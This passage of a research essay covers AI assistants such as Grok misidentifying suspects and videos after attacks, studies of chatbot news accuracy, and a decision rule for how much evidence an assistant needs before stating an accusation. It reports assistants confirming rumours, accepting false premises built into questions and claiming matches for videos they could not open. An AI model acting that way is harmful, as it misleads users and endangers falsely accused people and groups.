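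Something similar happened after the Kirk shooting, when the FBI released blurry pictures of the suspect and people used AI tools, including Grok, to sharpen them. Some of the results changed the suspect's facial structure and shirt, and one made the 22-year-old Robinson look much older. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, reposted an altered picture, so someone searching for it would have found it on an official account. The office later added a warning that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

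A threshold for stating facts may not cover pictures. An assistant that would never write "this is what the man looks like" can still produce a portrait that people will treat as the same claim.

### What the incident reports leave out

Nobody knows how often the assistants were right. Reporters look for errors because correct answers aren't newsworthy. CBS News found ten posts that named the wrong suspect, but not how many times users asked. Ten errors would be a rate of 1% if Grok answered a thousand such questions, and 50% if it answered twenty. Google told CBS News that the "vast majority" of queries about the topic returned accurate results, but gave no figure.

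Incident databases don't solve this, because an entry can repeat part of the rumour it corrects. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, on the Kirk errors, relies on a single report, from NewsGuard. Its summary repeats the rumour's false description of Mallinson as a "Utah Democrat". An assistant that retrieved this page could correctly say that Mallinson was not the shooter and still get his home and politics wrong.

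We also can't tell from the reports whether any reply caused violence. Mallinson and the two Groves suffered online abuse, but none of the reports traces a physical attack to an assistant's answer. To establish such a link, an investigator would have to know that an attacker had seen the answer, believed it and would not have attacked without it. In most of these cases the rumour was already circulating, so even an attacker who had seen Grok's reply would probably have seen other posts too.

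The most widely quoted count comes from a February 2026 report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It found that "AI information threats" had played a role in at least 15 major crises since July 2024, from the Southport murders to the Bondi attack. Horton (2026) explains in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident. Their count includes deepfakes, networks of fake accounts and attempts to corrupt the data that models learn from, as well as chatbot errors. Stockwell, one of the report's co-authors, says that in the Southport case someone deliberately used AI to make songs that called on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker. The count shows that AI-made falsehoods now regularly accompany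 crises, but it doesn't show that in each one an assistant misled someone who asked an honest question.

Full Fact has come closer to a systematic test of assistants. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, once shortly before they published their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

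Several of the 39 errors concerned places where there was unrest. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a video of a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton after the death of Henry Nowak. Two Gemini models wrongly said that a video of people throwing objects at police vehicles showed Belfast after a knife attack there. Two Gemini models and Grok also mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a large fire in Belfast. Grok accepted an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as a scene from a real arson attack in London. No model named the wrong culprit for an attack in any of the errors. About four in five of the errors from before publication concerned a picture or a video.

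Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its test gives no error rate either. It also chose claims that were already causing confusion, which are harder than average. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The objection about links is fair for a test of how well a model recognises images. But a model that can't open a video should reply that it can't, and ChatGPT instead matched a fire in Glasgow to a named street in Tel Aviv.

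The results were more encouraging in the second round of questions, when the assistants often corrected themselves because the fact check was online, and some cited it. This suggests that many of the first errors arose because there was no reliable page to find. Fact checks are little help in the first hours after an attack, before anyone has written them.

### Grok as a fact-checker

X users often ask Grok in public to check posts, so researchers can collect its replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something, and Grok typically answered in under three minutes. In Community Notes, where X users write corrections and rate each other's, the first note rated helpful typically appeared 21 hours after the original post. Among the posts that eventually got such a note, users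 had called on Grok first in 86% of cases. So Grok's answer may be the only check attached to a rumour on X for most of the first day.

Few people see a typical Grok answer. The median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok works more like a private resource than a public broadcast. But the median doesn't show how widely a rare answer can spread. The false claim about the London rally had about 45,000 times as many views as the median reply, and a developer can't tell in advance which reply a columnist will pick up.

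*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post was true or correct. When Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it judged 51% of the posts true. People therefore ask about true posts as well as false ones, and an assistant that treated every questioned post as a rumour would mislead roughly as many people as one that accepted every post as true.

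Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2% of the posts for which Wack and Warren had an answer. Another 20% got a mixed verdict, and some of those replies may have explained that a claim was unconfirmed. Only 30% of the answers named or linked a source. About 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches, much as the reply about Hill did, and the remaining 10% offered no evidence. Another AI model sorted the answers into these categories, and human coders agreed with it only moderately well on the verdicts, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

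The accuracy of the verdicts is harder to establish. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. (Bobek and colleagues give 54.5%, probably from another version of the same study.) The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, so by that measure Grok was about as close to a professional as another professional was. Many of the posts were presumably matters of interpretation, on which careful people differ. Whether Michael Mallinson shot Charlie Kirk is a question of fact, and the study provides little information about how Grok handles such questions.

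Wack and Warren also compared a sample of Grok's verdicts with those of Perplexity's search model. Excluding claims it could not resolve, Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. This agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts were correct, because both assistants search the same web and can repeat the same error. For example, both companies' accounts on X wrongly said that Kirk was alive.

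### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of how assistants handle fresh news. For fourteen days in February 2026, the researchers collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day an AI model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a name, a figure or a place. Six assistants with web search answered all 2,100 questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

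Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 scored 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 69.0%. Someone who had read only the incident reports would probably have expected much lower scores, especially for Grok. These assistants can find facts about events that are hours old, if someone has published them.

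Multiple choice makes the task easier, though, because the right answer is on the page. The researchers asked the questions both with and without the options on one day in April. Average accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them. The strongest models lost 11 to 13 percentage points, and the weakest lost 22. Ordinary users don't supply five options, so the lower figures are closer to what they would experience.

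Every assistant did worst in Hindi. The average score was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote and understood Hindi well, but their searches often led them to English pages. When asked what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, they relied on English sources, which gave 10% to 12%, instead of the Hindi article, which gave 7%. The gap exists partly because the Hindi service covers more local news, and the researchers' use of American servers may have widened it. This weakness matters because the child-kidnapping rumours in India spread from village to village, and English pages are least likely to cover the facts there.

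Suzgun and colleagues then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the assistant had failed to find anything relevant. In another 33%, it had found a page on the same topic with different details and answered faithfully from that page. These two retrieval failures account for over 70% of the errors, while only 3% came from misreading the correct source. Three AI models did the sorting and all agreed on little more than half the cases, but the gap is too large for their disagreements to change the conclusion. When the researchers switched off web search for the English questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

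A better search engine would therefore fix much of what went wrong in this test, but it would help less in the first hours after an attack. All 2,100 questions had answers in published articles. When the police have not named anyone, the correct answer to "who did it?" is that nobody has established it, and the main test never included that option.

### When the question contains the rumour

A smaller experiment in the same study added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". The researchers took questions about real events from the US and Canada service and altered one detail in each so that the question assumed something false, which made the sixth option correct. One article described the nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the six survivors, and one of the other options repeated the article's description of the dead.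 Four assistants answered 100 such questions each. The researchers also recorded whether each assistant's reasoning showed that it had noticed the false assumption, regardless of which option it chose.

| Assistant | Correct on the 2,100 ordinary questions | Correct when the question assumed something false | Noticed the false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
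| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing among six options. In 64% of cases, it answered as if the false assumption were true. Claude detected the problem far more often than it chose the right option, so its score probably understates how useful it would be in conversation. A user who reads that the description fits the dead and not the survivors has learned the main point, even if the assistant then adds a wrong detail.

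This result matters more for rumours than the high scores do, because people who have heard a rumour build it into their questions. Someone who asks why Michael Mallinson shot Charlie Kirk has already assumed the rumour that he did it is true. Suzgun and colleagues found that assistants tend to accept the user's version of events and then look for material that fits it. After an attack, they can find plenty of such material in the posts that spread the rumour.

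The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the researchers made the false details subtle. They describe the results as a probe of the models' limits, not a measure of everyday performance. A crude rumour about a named killer might be easier to catch than a description of avalanche victims applied to the survivors. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because a true account of each event was available online, which often isn't the case in the first hours after an attack. The test was small and only in English, and it did not cover people who ask outright whether a rumour is true, as users did when they asked Grok about Mallinson and it confirmed the rumour.

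Developers have released newer models since February 2026, and these may handle false assumptions better. Full Fact's trial included one model slightly newer than those in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that mistook the Polish procession for a protest in Southampton. Accuracy on ordinary news questions is a poor guide to whether a new model handles false assumptions better. On questions from the same four days and the same BBC service, GPT-5 was eight points behind Grok 4 when the questions were ordinary and 51 points behind when they assumed something false.

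## Should the standard of evidence rise with the danger?

Better search would prevent many of these errors, but no search can reveal who carried out an attack before anyone has found out. In the first hours, an assistant may have one witness, a local news report that relies on an unnamed official, and thousands of posts. Its developer has to decide how much evidence is enough for it to state "X did it" as fact. The argument for demanding more when a mistake could get people hurt goes like this:

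1. Evidence about a recent attack is almost never complete, so an assistant that states anything about it as fact must treat some incomplete evidence as enough.
2. How much is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
3. In a dangerous moment, a false attribution claim does far more harm than usual, while the cost of waiting for better evidence rises much less.
4. An assistant should therefore need stronger evidence for attribution claims in a dangerous moment.

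Philosophers have argued about the first two premises since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with scientists in mind. The third premise is empirical. The attack on the Southport mosque supports the part about harm. The part about waiting is easier to doubt, because releasing the knife attacker's real name on the first evening might have stopped the rumour early.

### How bad a mistake would be

Rudner (1953) gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles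 has no defects.

The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Institutions often have to choose which of these two errors to guard against. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. An assistant that names a culprit is in a position like the court's, and the danger of violence raises the standard of evidence for the accusation. If someone near the scene asks whether a gunman is still at large, the assistant is in a position like the emergency room's, and the same danger can lower the standard for a warning to stay indoors.

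An assistant might avoid deciding whether the evidence is good enough by reporting only how probable the claim is, as *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) recommends for scientists. A laboratory that tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. If the laboratory reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide. An assistant's users differ even more in how they want to use an answer, so on this view it should tell them all that there is, say, an 80% chance that X did it.

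Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 80% has accepted another hypothesis, that the evidence supports 80% and not 60%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Language models face this difficulty in practice, because an overconfident model reports probabilities that are too high.

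Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, added that value judgements affect the choice of method, the description of the data and the interpretation, long before anyone writes a report. In a 1978 study, for example, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Classifying a doubtful slide as cancer risks needless regulation, while classifying it as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

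Before an assistant gives a probability, its developer has similarly decided whether the search includes anonymous posts, whether a report with an unnamed source counts as evidence, and whether ten similar posts count as ten reports or one. The last decision alone can make a doubtful claim look nearly certain, as the earlier example of copied reports showed. A user who sees only the final figure cannot tell what the developer decided.

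Giving a probability also works poorly when the claim is an accusation. The doctor and the vet are each responsible for their own patients, but a user who reads that a named man is 80% likely to be a killer may act against the man, who has no say. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. An answer about a suspect resembles a public decision in that people other than the user bear the consequences.

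### Do the stakes change what anyone knows?

Rudner's argument is about when to accept a claim. Some philosophers go further and hold that the stakes affect whether a person *knows* it, a thesis called *pragmatic encroachment*. The usual example comes from Keith DeRose, and *A Remark on the Bank Cases* quotes a later version by Jason Stanley. Hannah and her wife drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, intending to deposit their pay, and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If they have no bills due, it seems right for her to say she knows it will be open tomorrow. But if they have a bill to pay and almost nothing in their account, and her wife points out that banks change their hours, it seems right for Hannah to say she doesn't know, even though she has the same memory to go on.

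Fantl and McGrath (2002) thought that intuitions like these were too weak to settle the matter, so in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* they argued from a link between knowledge and action. If you know that a train stops in Foxboro, and you know that if it does, boarding it is the best thing you can do, then you know that boarding is the best thing you can do, and it is rational to board. But if your career depends on getting to Foxboro and you have only a stranger's casual word that the train stops there, it is not rational to board without checking, so you don't know that it stops. A holidaymaker who doesn't much mind where the train stops may know it on the same evidence.

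*Moral encroachment* is the thesis that moral considerations, such as the risk of wronging someone, can have a similar effect. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, describes a club with about 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. A member sees a well-dressed black man in the lobby and concludes that he works there. Of the 55 black people in the building, 50 are staff, so the probability that she is right is 91%. Most of us would believe a forecast of rain with that probability. Basu argues that the belief about the man is still unjustified, because it risks wronging him as well as being false. Sarah Moss, as Basu explains, focuses on the type of evidence, because someone who infers a fact about an individual from a statistic about a group can lose sight of the possibility that this person is an exception.

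People often infer an attacker's religion from the type of attack, which means using a statistic about past attackers in place of evidence about this one. Even if the statistic is accurate, the guess will sometimes be wrong, and innocent members of that religion will suffer for the mistake.

Both theses have critics. *A Remark on the Bank Cases* argues that readers understand Hannah's words differently in the two stories. They take her to mean that the bank is usually open on Saturdays when nothing depends on it, but that it will be open on this particular Saturday when a bill is due. Her memory supports the first claim but was never enough to establish the second. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020) presents Gardiner's argument that racist beliefs are irrational because they do not fit the evidence, often through mistakes about statistics,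 and not because they are immoral. Moss published *Moral Encroachment* in 2018 and *How to Do Without Encroachment* in 2024.

Purists, the philosophers who reject encroachment, hold that the stakes change what a person should do or say, but not what the evidence supports. Fantl and McGrath discuss two versions of this reply. Richard Foley separates rational belief, which depends only on the evidence, from responsible belief, which requires more checking when more is at stake. Keith Lehrer holds that when a great deal depends on a claim, people should be cautious about giving their word for it, even if they know it is true. Boyd, in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, likewise argues that the case for encroachment confuses two kinds of judgement. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, considers a related reply, that high stakes can stop Hannah from relying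 on something she still knows.

Lehrer's version comes closest to an assistant's situation, but a developer doesn't have to decide who is right about knowledge. Fantl and McGrath agree with the purists that high stakes are not evidence. Needing to reach Foxboro does not make the train more likely to stop there. Both sides can therefore accept that when more depends on a claim, its probability stays the same but one should be slower to vouch for it. Some versions of moral encroachment also apply to degrees of confidence. A developer should keep these out of the assistant's estimates, because an estimate that moved with the stakes would no longer match how often the assistant is right.

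### Is a moving threshold honest?

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 93% chance that X carried out an attack. It normally states a claim as fact if it is at least 90% sure, but in a dangerous moment it requires 99%. It would therefore normally say that X did it, but would withhold the claim in a dangerous moment, even though the evidence is the same. A critic could call this dishonest, because the assistant is withholding the claim on account of how people might react.

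A higher threshold changes only whether the assistant vouches for the claim. A newspaper editor who is fairly sure of a killer's name does not lie to readers by waiting for a second source before printing it. The critic would be right if the assistant also changed its estimate. It would deceive users by giving the probability as 50%, calling the claim baseless or replying that nothing pointed to X.

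With the higher threshold, users can rely more on what the assistant states, but they may misread what it leaves out. Someone used to getting a name when the evidence is good may conclude that there is no suspect. The assistant can prevent this by telling users that it needs stronger evidence than usual for accusations after an attack. The developer can also publish the rule so that users know why the assistant's answers change.

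The case is harder when a user asks directly how likely it is that X did it. Even a carefully stated 93% is an accusation, and people who share it may leave out the number. It would be dishonest for the assistant to give a lower figure or pretend to have no estimate, but it can decline to give odds on a named person and explain why. This is less than full candour, but the user knows exactly what the assistant is withholding.

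If value judgements affect the estimate too, as the liver slides suggest, a developer could add caution twice, by discounting doubtful sources more heavily in a dangerous moment and by raising the threshold. It is better to weigh sources the same way at all times and put the extra caution in the threshold, where others can examine it. Douglas similarly holds that values may determine how much evidence a claim needs but may never replace evidence, though Kevin Elliott finds her broader distinction between direct and indirect roles for values ambiguous. A written threshold makes it easier to check that the extra caution stays out of the estimate, but it does not remove the judgements behind the estimate. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) points out that the argument from inductive risk itself assumes that social and ethical values should not determine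 what the evidence is.

### Objections to raising the threshold at all

Some people will object that adults are entitled to whatever is known, and that a developer whose assistant withholds a claim it is 93% sure of is treating every user as a potential member of a mob. Most people who ask about an attack will never hurt anyone. If the assistant is well calibrated, about 93 of every 100 claims it withholds at that level of confidence are true, and the people who asked are denied that information.

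However, users usually lose only a name or a motive for a few hours or days, and they still get the rest of the answer. In the other seven cases, an innocent person may have to leave home, as Christi Hill did, or a crowd may attack people who merely belong to the same group. Users' right to decide for themselves does not include deciding how much danger a stranger should face. The objection is much stronger when users need the information to protect themselves, or when they are about to vote and the claim concerns their government. Waiting does more harm in those cases, and the threshold should reflect that.

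A different objection is that it would be simpler to use a high standard all the time. The assistant would not have to recognise danger, and nobody could accuse the developer of choosing convenient moments for caution. But as Jeffrey explained, using the strictest standard for everything gives the wrong answer for every less demanding use. An assistant that needed 99% certainty for any statement would hedge about restaurant opening hours and football transfers, and users would get used to ignoring its warnings before they came to one that mattered.

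Jeffrey also mentioned the option of deciding separately for each use. Unlike a textbook, an assistant can do this, because it writes each reply separately and can apply different thresholds to different claims. It can't do this perfectly, because a journalist and someone looking for a target may ask the same question.

Criminal courts seem to show that a fixed standard can work, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt for both petty theft and murder. *Criminal Proof* (Ross, 2023) questions whether they should use the same standard for both. It rejects a radically flexible standard based on consequences but defends a modestly flexible one. A Jotwell review of Moss's work on legal proof suggests that "beyond reasonable doubt" could itself mean enough confidence to be morally sufficient for the stakes. The confidence required would then already vary from case to case under the same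 wording.

The case for a constant standard is convincing for claims that a named private person committed murder. If false, such a claim can ruin that person's life even when no riot is likely, so the threshold should always be high, and raising it further in a dangerous moment may make little difference. Raising the threshold matters more for claims about a group or a motive, such as "the attacker was a migrant". An assistant might reasonably make such a claim about an old case with 90% confidence, but that would not have been enough on the evening after the Southport stabbing.

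The strongest objection is that, if rumours grow when people lack facts, withholding a probably true claim may do more harm in a dangerous moment than on an ordinary day. If that harm rose in the same proportion as the harm from a false claim, there would be no reason to change the threshold. The Southport case suggests that the two do not rise together. On the second day, the most useful fact was that the name in circulation was false. The police had announced this well before the riot, so an assistant could have stated it under any reasonable threshold, even without knowing the true name. But a higher threshold might do harm if only the true name could stop a rumour and the evidence for it was good but not excellent.

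### Objections to raising it badly

The remaining objections are mainly about how a developer raises the threshold. One is that a high standard favours the official account, because a police or government statement often seems to meet it first, and that account may be false. On 11 March 2004, three days before a Spanish general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and the United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. Islamist extremists had carried out the attack. On 13 March, a policeman and his son in Pamplona killed a baker who had refused to put up an anti-ETA poster.

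An assistant that accepted the Spanish government's word would have repeated, at a dangerous moment, the false claim that ETA was responsible. If it had applied the higher threshold to the government as well, it would have withheld that claim, though it could still have reported that ministers blamed ETA. An official statement is evidence, but its strength depends on whether the officials were in a position to know and whether they had something to gain, as the Spanish government may have had with an election three days away.

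An assistant should not require official confirmation, because evidence from other sources can be strong enough without it. In May 2020, Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an encounter with officers. A bystander's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. Once journalists had verified the video, an assistant could have stated what it showed, regardless of the police statement. It would have needed further evidence, such as a medical finding, to state the cause of death.

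Another worry is that users who don't get a name will go to a less careful assistant or back to the posts. This is a good objection to refusal but a weaker one to withholding, because users at least learn that the names in circulation are guesses before they look elsewhere. Some will still leave because they want a culprit. Many of them have probably already seen a name, as people had when they asked Grok about Hill, and repeating it to keep them would confirm the rumour. How many users would leave and what they would do next are empirical questions. The answers could change how much a cautious assistant achieves, but not how well supported a doubtful accusation is.

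Caution may also favour one political side. An assistant might require near certainty before stating that an attacker was an Islamist but much less before stating that one was a neo-Nazi, or the reverse, even if its developer didn't intend this. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalisations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify, not harder. A developer who reasoned this way could end up with a low threshold for claims that reflect well on a vulnerable group and a high one for claims that reflect badly on it.

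Reassuring claims need evidence too. After the Southport stabbing, the police said they were not treating it as terrorism. Three months later, prosecutors charged Axel Rudakubana with producing the poison ricin and possessing an al-Qaeda training manual. The charges did not show that he was a Muslim or a migrant, or that he had a terrorist motive. But an assistant that had said before the charges that he had no extremist material would have gone beyond the evidence, and people who already suspected a cover-up could have pointed to a real error.

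The simplest safeguard is to use the same threshold for every answer to the same question about an event. If the question is why someone carried out an attack, "Islamism", "white supremacy", "hatred of the government" and "mental illness" should all need equally strong evidence. Douglas uses the term *procedural objectivity* for a process that gives the same result whoever carries it out, like marking a multiple-choice exam. A shared threshold makes the process more objective in this sense, although people still have to judge how strong the evidence is.

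A false claim about a small minority with a mosque nearby may be more dangerous than a false claim about supporters of a large political party. If a developer set the threshold for each claim strictly by its risk, the assistant would state some motives sooner than others. If the developer instead treats all the answers equally, using the threshold that suits the most dangerous possible one, the assistant will sometimes withhold a claim that would have done little harm. That drawback seems worth accepting while the facts are unclear, because users can check that the rule is the same for everyone. The developer also has to test whether the assistant applies the rule equally in practice. If an assistant consistently withheld one side's crimes and named the other's, that would be a reason not to let it raise its threshold at all, and not just a criticism of how it did so.

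## Setting the threshold for stating a claim

Rudner's argument gives a reason to demand more evidence when errors are worse, but it does not give a number. To get one, a developer has to compare what happens if the assistant states a claim with what happens if it withholds it. Let a true statement be worth *b*, let a false one cost *h*, and let withholding cost *c*, all in the same units. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, stating it is worth on average

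p × b − (1 − p) × h

and withholding it is worth −c. Stating the claim is the better choice when the first quantity is larger than the second, which gives the rule

state the claim only if p > (h − c) / (h + b)

The figures here are invented, and the unit is the value of one correct answer to one user, so b = 1. Suppose someone asks which band is headlining a festival. A wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good (h = 1), and getting no answer is a small annoyance (c = 0.2), so the threshold is 0.8 / 2, or 0.40. If the claim is that a certain man carried out yesterday's attack, a false statement might do 50 units of harm (h = 50), which raises the threshold to 49.8 / 51, or about 0.98. But if silence lets a rumour spread that endangers other people, withholding the claim might do 10 units of harm instead of 0.2 (c = 10), which lowers the threshold to 40 / 51, or about 0.78.

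The last figure quantifies the objection that withholding can itself be dangerous. The objection is sound, but withholding has to do a lot of harm before it lowers the threshold much. With h = 50, the threshold stays above 0.90 until that harm is about four times the value of a correct answer. Withholding does less harm if the assistant explains what is known instead of refusing, so a developer who improves that explanation can set a higher threshold.

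In the festival example, the rule gives a threshold of 0.40, so the assistant would state as fact some claims that it thinks are probably false. This would mislead users about how much it knows. The formula accounts only for consequences, so a developer also needs to set a minimum confidence for stating a claim as fact, such as the 90% in the earlier example. When the assistant's confidence falls between the formula's threshold and this minimum, it can still offer its answer as a guess.

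When the potential harm is large, it is easier to think about the doubt that the rule allows, which is (b + c) / (b + h). With h = 50 and c = 0.2, the assistant may state the claim if the chance of error is below 2.4%. Doubling the harm to 100 halves the permitted doubt to 1.2%. Although the threshold rises only from 97.6% to 98.8%, an assistant whose claims all sat at the threshold would accuse half as many innocent people.

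Most false claims lead to no violence, so h has to be an average. If a false claim adds a one in 1,000 chance of an outcome 50,000 times as bad as a correct answer is good, that outcome contributes 50 to h. When tensions are low, the added chance might be only one in 100,000, and the contribution 0.5. Escalation risk enters the formula through h, and a hundredfold rise in that risk can mean that an ordinary factual claim needs near certainty.

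### When danger lowers the threshold

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a gunman is still inside a shopping centre. A true warning may save a life, so set b = 50. A false one sends people home for nothing, so set h = 5. Keep c, the harm of silence, at 0.2, because b already includes the lives that a true warning saves. The threshold is 4.8 / 55, or about 0.09. The 20% chance is above that, so the assistant should tell people to stay away, but it should not name the gunman even if it is 90% sure who he is.

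The assistant can give this warning without overstating what it knows. It can say that there may be a gunman in the building, which is true when the probability is 20%, rather than that there is one. False alarms can also do serious harm. If a warning would send thousands of frightened people into one stairwell, h might be 50 instead of 5, and the threshold would rise to about 0.50.

A low threshold for warnings can also let through accusations that incite violence. The WhatsApp messages that led to the killings in Rainpada were warnings, as were the rumours of an approaching army that Horowitz describes. A developer should therefore apply the low threshold only to the part of a warning that tells people where the danger is and what to do. Any description of the people to fear is an accusation and needs as much evidence as any other accusation.

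### Different claims, different thresholds

An answer about an attack usually contains several claims, and getting some of them wrong does much more harm than getting others wrong. The table applies the formula to five kinds of claim in a dangerous moment. The inputs are again invented, and a developer could reasonably choose others.

| Claim | b | h | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the attacker | 1 | 200 | 1 | 0.99 |
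| The attacker's group or motive | 1 | 200 | 5 | 0.97 |
| A video is genuine, or is fake | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The number of dead | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| People should leave an area | 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The first two rows have the same h because a false claim about a group can be as dangerous as a wrong name. Withholding the group or motive probably does more harm than withholding a name, because so many users ask about it and will guess if nobody tells them. A developer who doubts that difference would set both thresholds at 0.99. On a quiet day, the figures for a group might be h = 10 and c = 0.1, which gives 0.90.

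An assistant needs two thresholds for judging a video, because calling it "genuine" and calling it "fake" can both do harm, and Grok has wrongly made both claims. With both thresholds at 0.90, the assistant calls a video genuine if the probability that it's genuine is above 90%, calls it fake if that probability is below 10%, and otherwise says it can't tell. If the developer set a threshold only for "genuine", the assistant might treat every video that fell short of it as fake.

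Early death tolls are often wrong, but newsrooms correct them within hours and the errors rarely implicate anyone. The assistant can also make a weaker claim, since "at least three" may meet the threshold when "three" does not.

Each claim in a sentence has to meet its own threshold. If an assistant is 95% sure of an attacker's name, 95% sure of the attacker's religion and 95% sure of the motive, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 86%. This is easy to miss when one fluent sentence combines all three. The assistant can avoid the problem by stating where the attack happened and how many people died, and leaving out the name, religion and motive.

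### When many users get the same answer

A newspaper's mistake reaches only its own readers, while a popular assistant can give the same wrong name to a large share of the people who ask. The number of users alone doesn't justify a higher threshold, though. If a million users ask, and each reply does the same good or harm as a single one would, then b, h and c all grow a millionfold and the factor cancels out of the threshold.

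Harm may grow faster than the audience. One person who believes a false accusation may send an ugly message, but several hundred in the same town can form a crowd. The value of a correct name to each user stays about the same. If a thousand replies cause total harm of 200,000, then h is 200 per reply, even if a single reply alone would have caused 50. The harm from silence may grow in the same way, because a rumour spreads more easily among a million people without an answer than among ten. Developers should base their figures on everyone likely to get the answer, not on one conversation.

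Shared errors are also harder to notice. Suppose a hundred people each read a different newspaper, and each newspaper has an independent 2% chance of naming the wrong man. On average two newspapers will do so, and the other 98 will contradict them. If the hundred people instead rely on one assistant with the same error rate, the average number misled is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all of them get the wrong name. Those who compare answers may then take their agreement as confirmation, although they have a single source.

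Variation between replies creates the opposite problem. An assistant's estimate of the same probability may vary slightly with the wording of the question and the posts it retrieves. If it usually puts a claim at 80% but puts it above 98% in one reply in a thousand, then 10,000 questions will produce about ten accusations. People can share a single wrong reply, and a determined user can keep asking until the assistant names someone. It is safer for the developer's system to decide once whether a claim meets the threshold, and to use that decision in every reply until the evidence changes.

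### Where the rule comes from

The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this choice for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that can't tell a 3 from an 8 may do better to pass the character to a clerk than to guess. Engineers call this a *reject option*. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading and *t* for a rejection, the machine should accept its best guess only when that guess has a probability of at least 1 − *t* of being right. The formula above gives the same threshold when b = 0, h = 1 and c = *t*.

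Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still invent facts. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose printing a *confidence target* in each question. Under the instructions, the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. This is the same rule with b = 1 and c = 0. A target of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. The 0.98 threshold in the example of the accused man would require a penalty of 49.

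Kalai and colleagues considered matching the penalty for an error to the harm it causes, but called this "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their objection is convincing for the tests they were writing about, which are general and need many companies to agree on them. It is less convincing for a developer who needs penalties for only a handful of claims about attacks and can revise them after each crisis. Setting a rough penalty for misnaming a killer and a lower one for getting a festival line-up wrong is better than using a single penalty for both.

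### Whether models can follow a threshold

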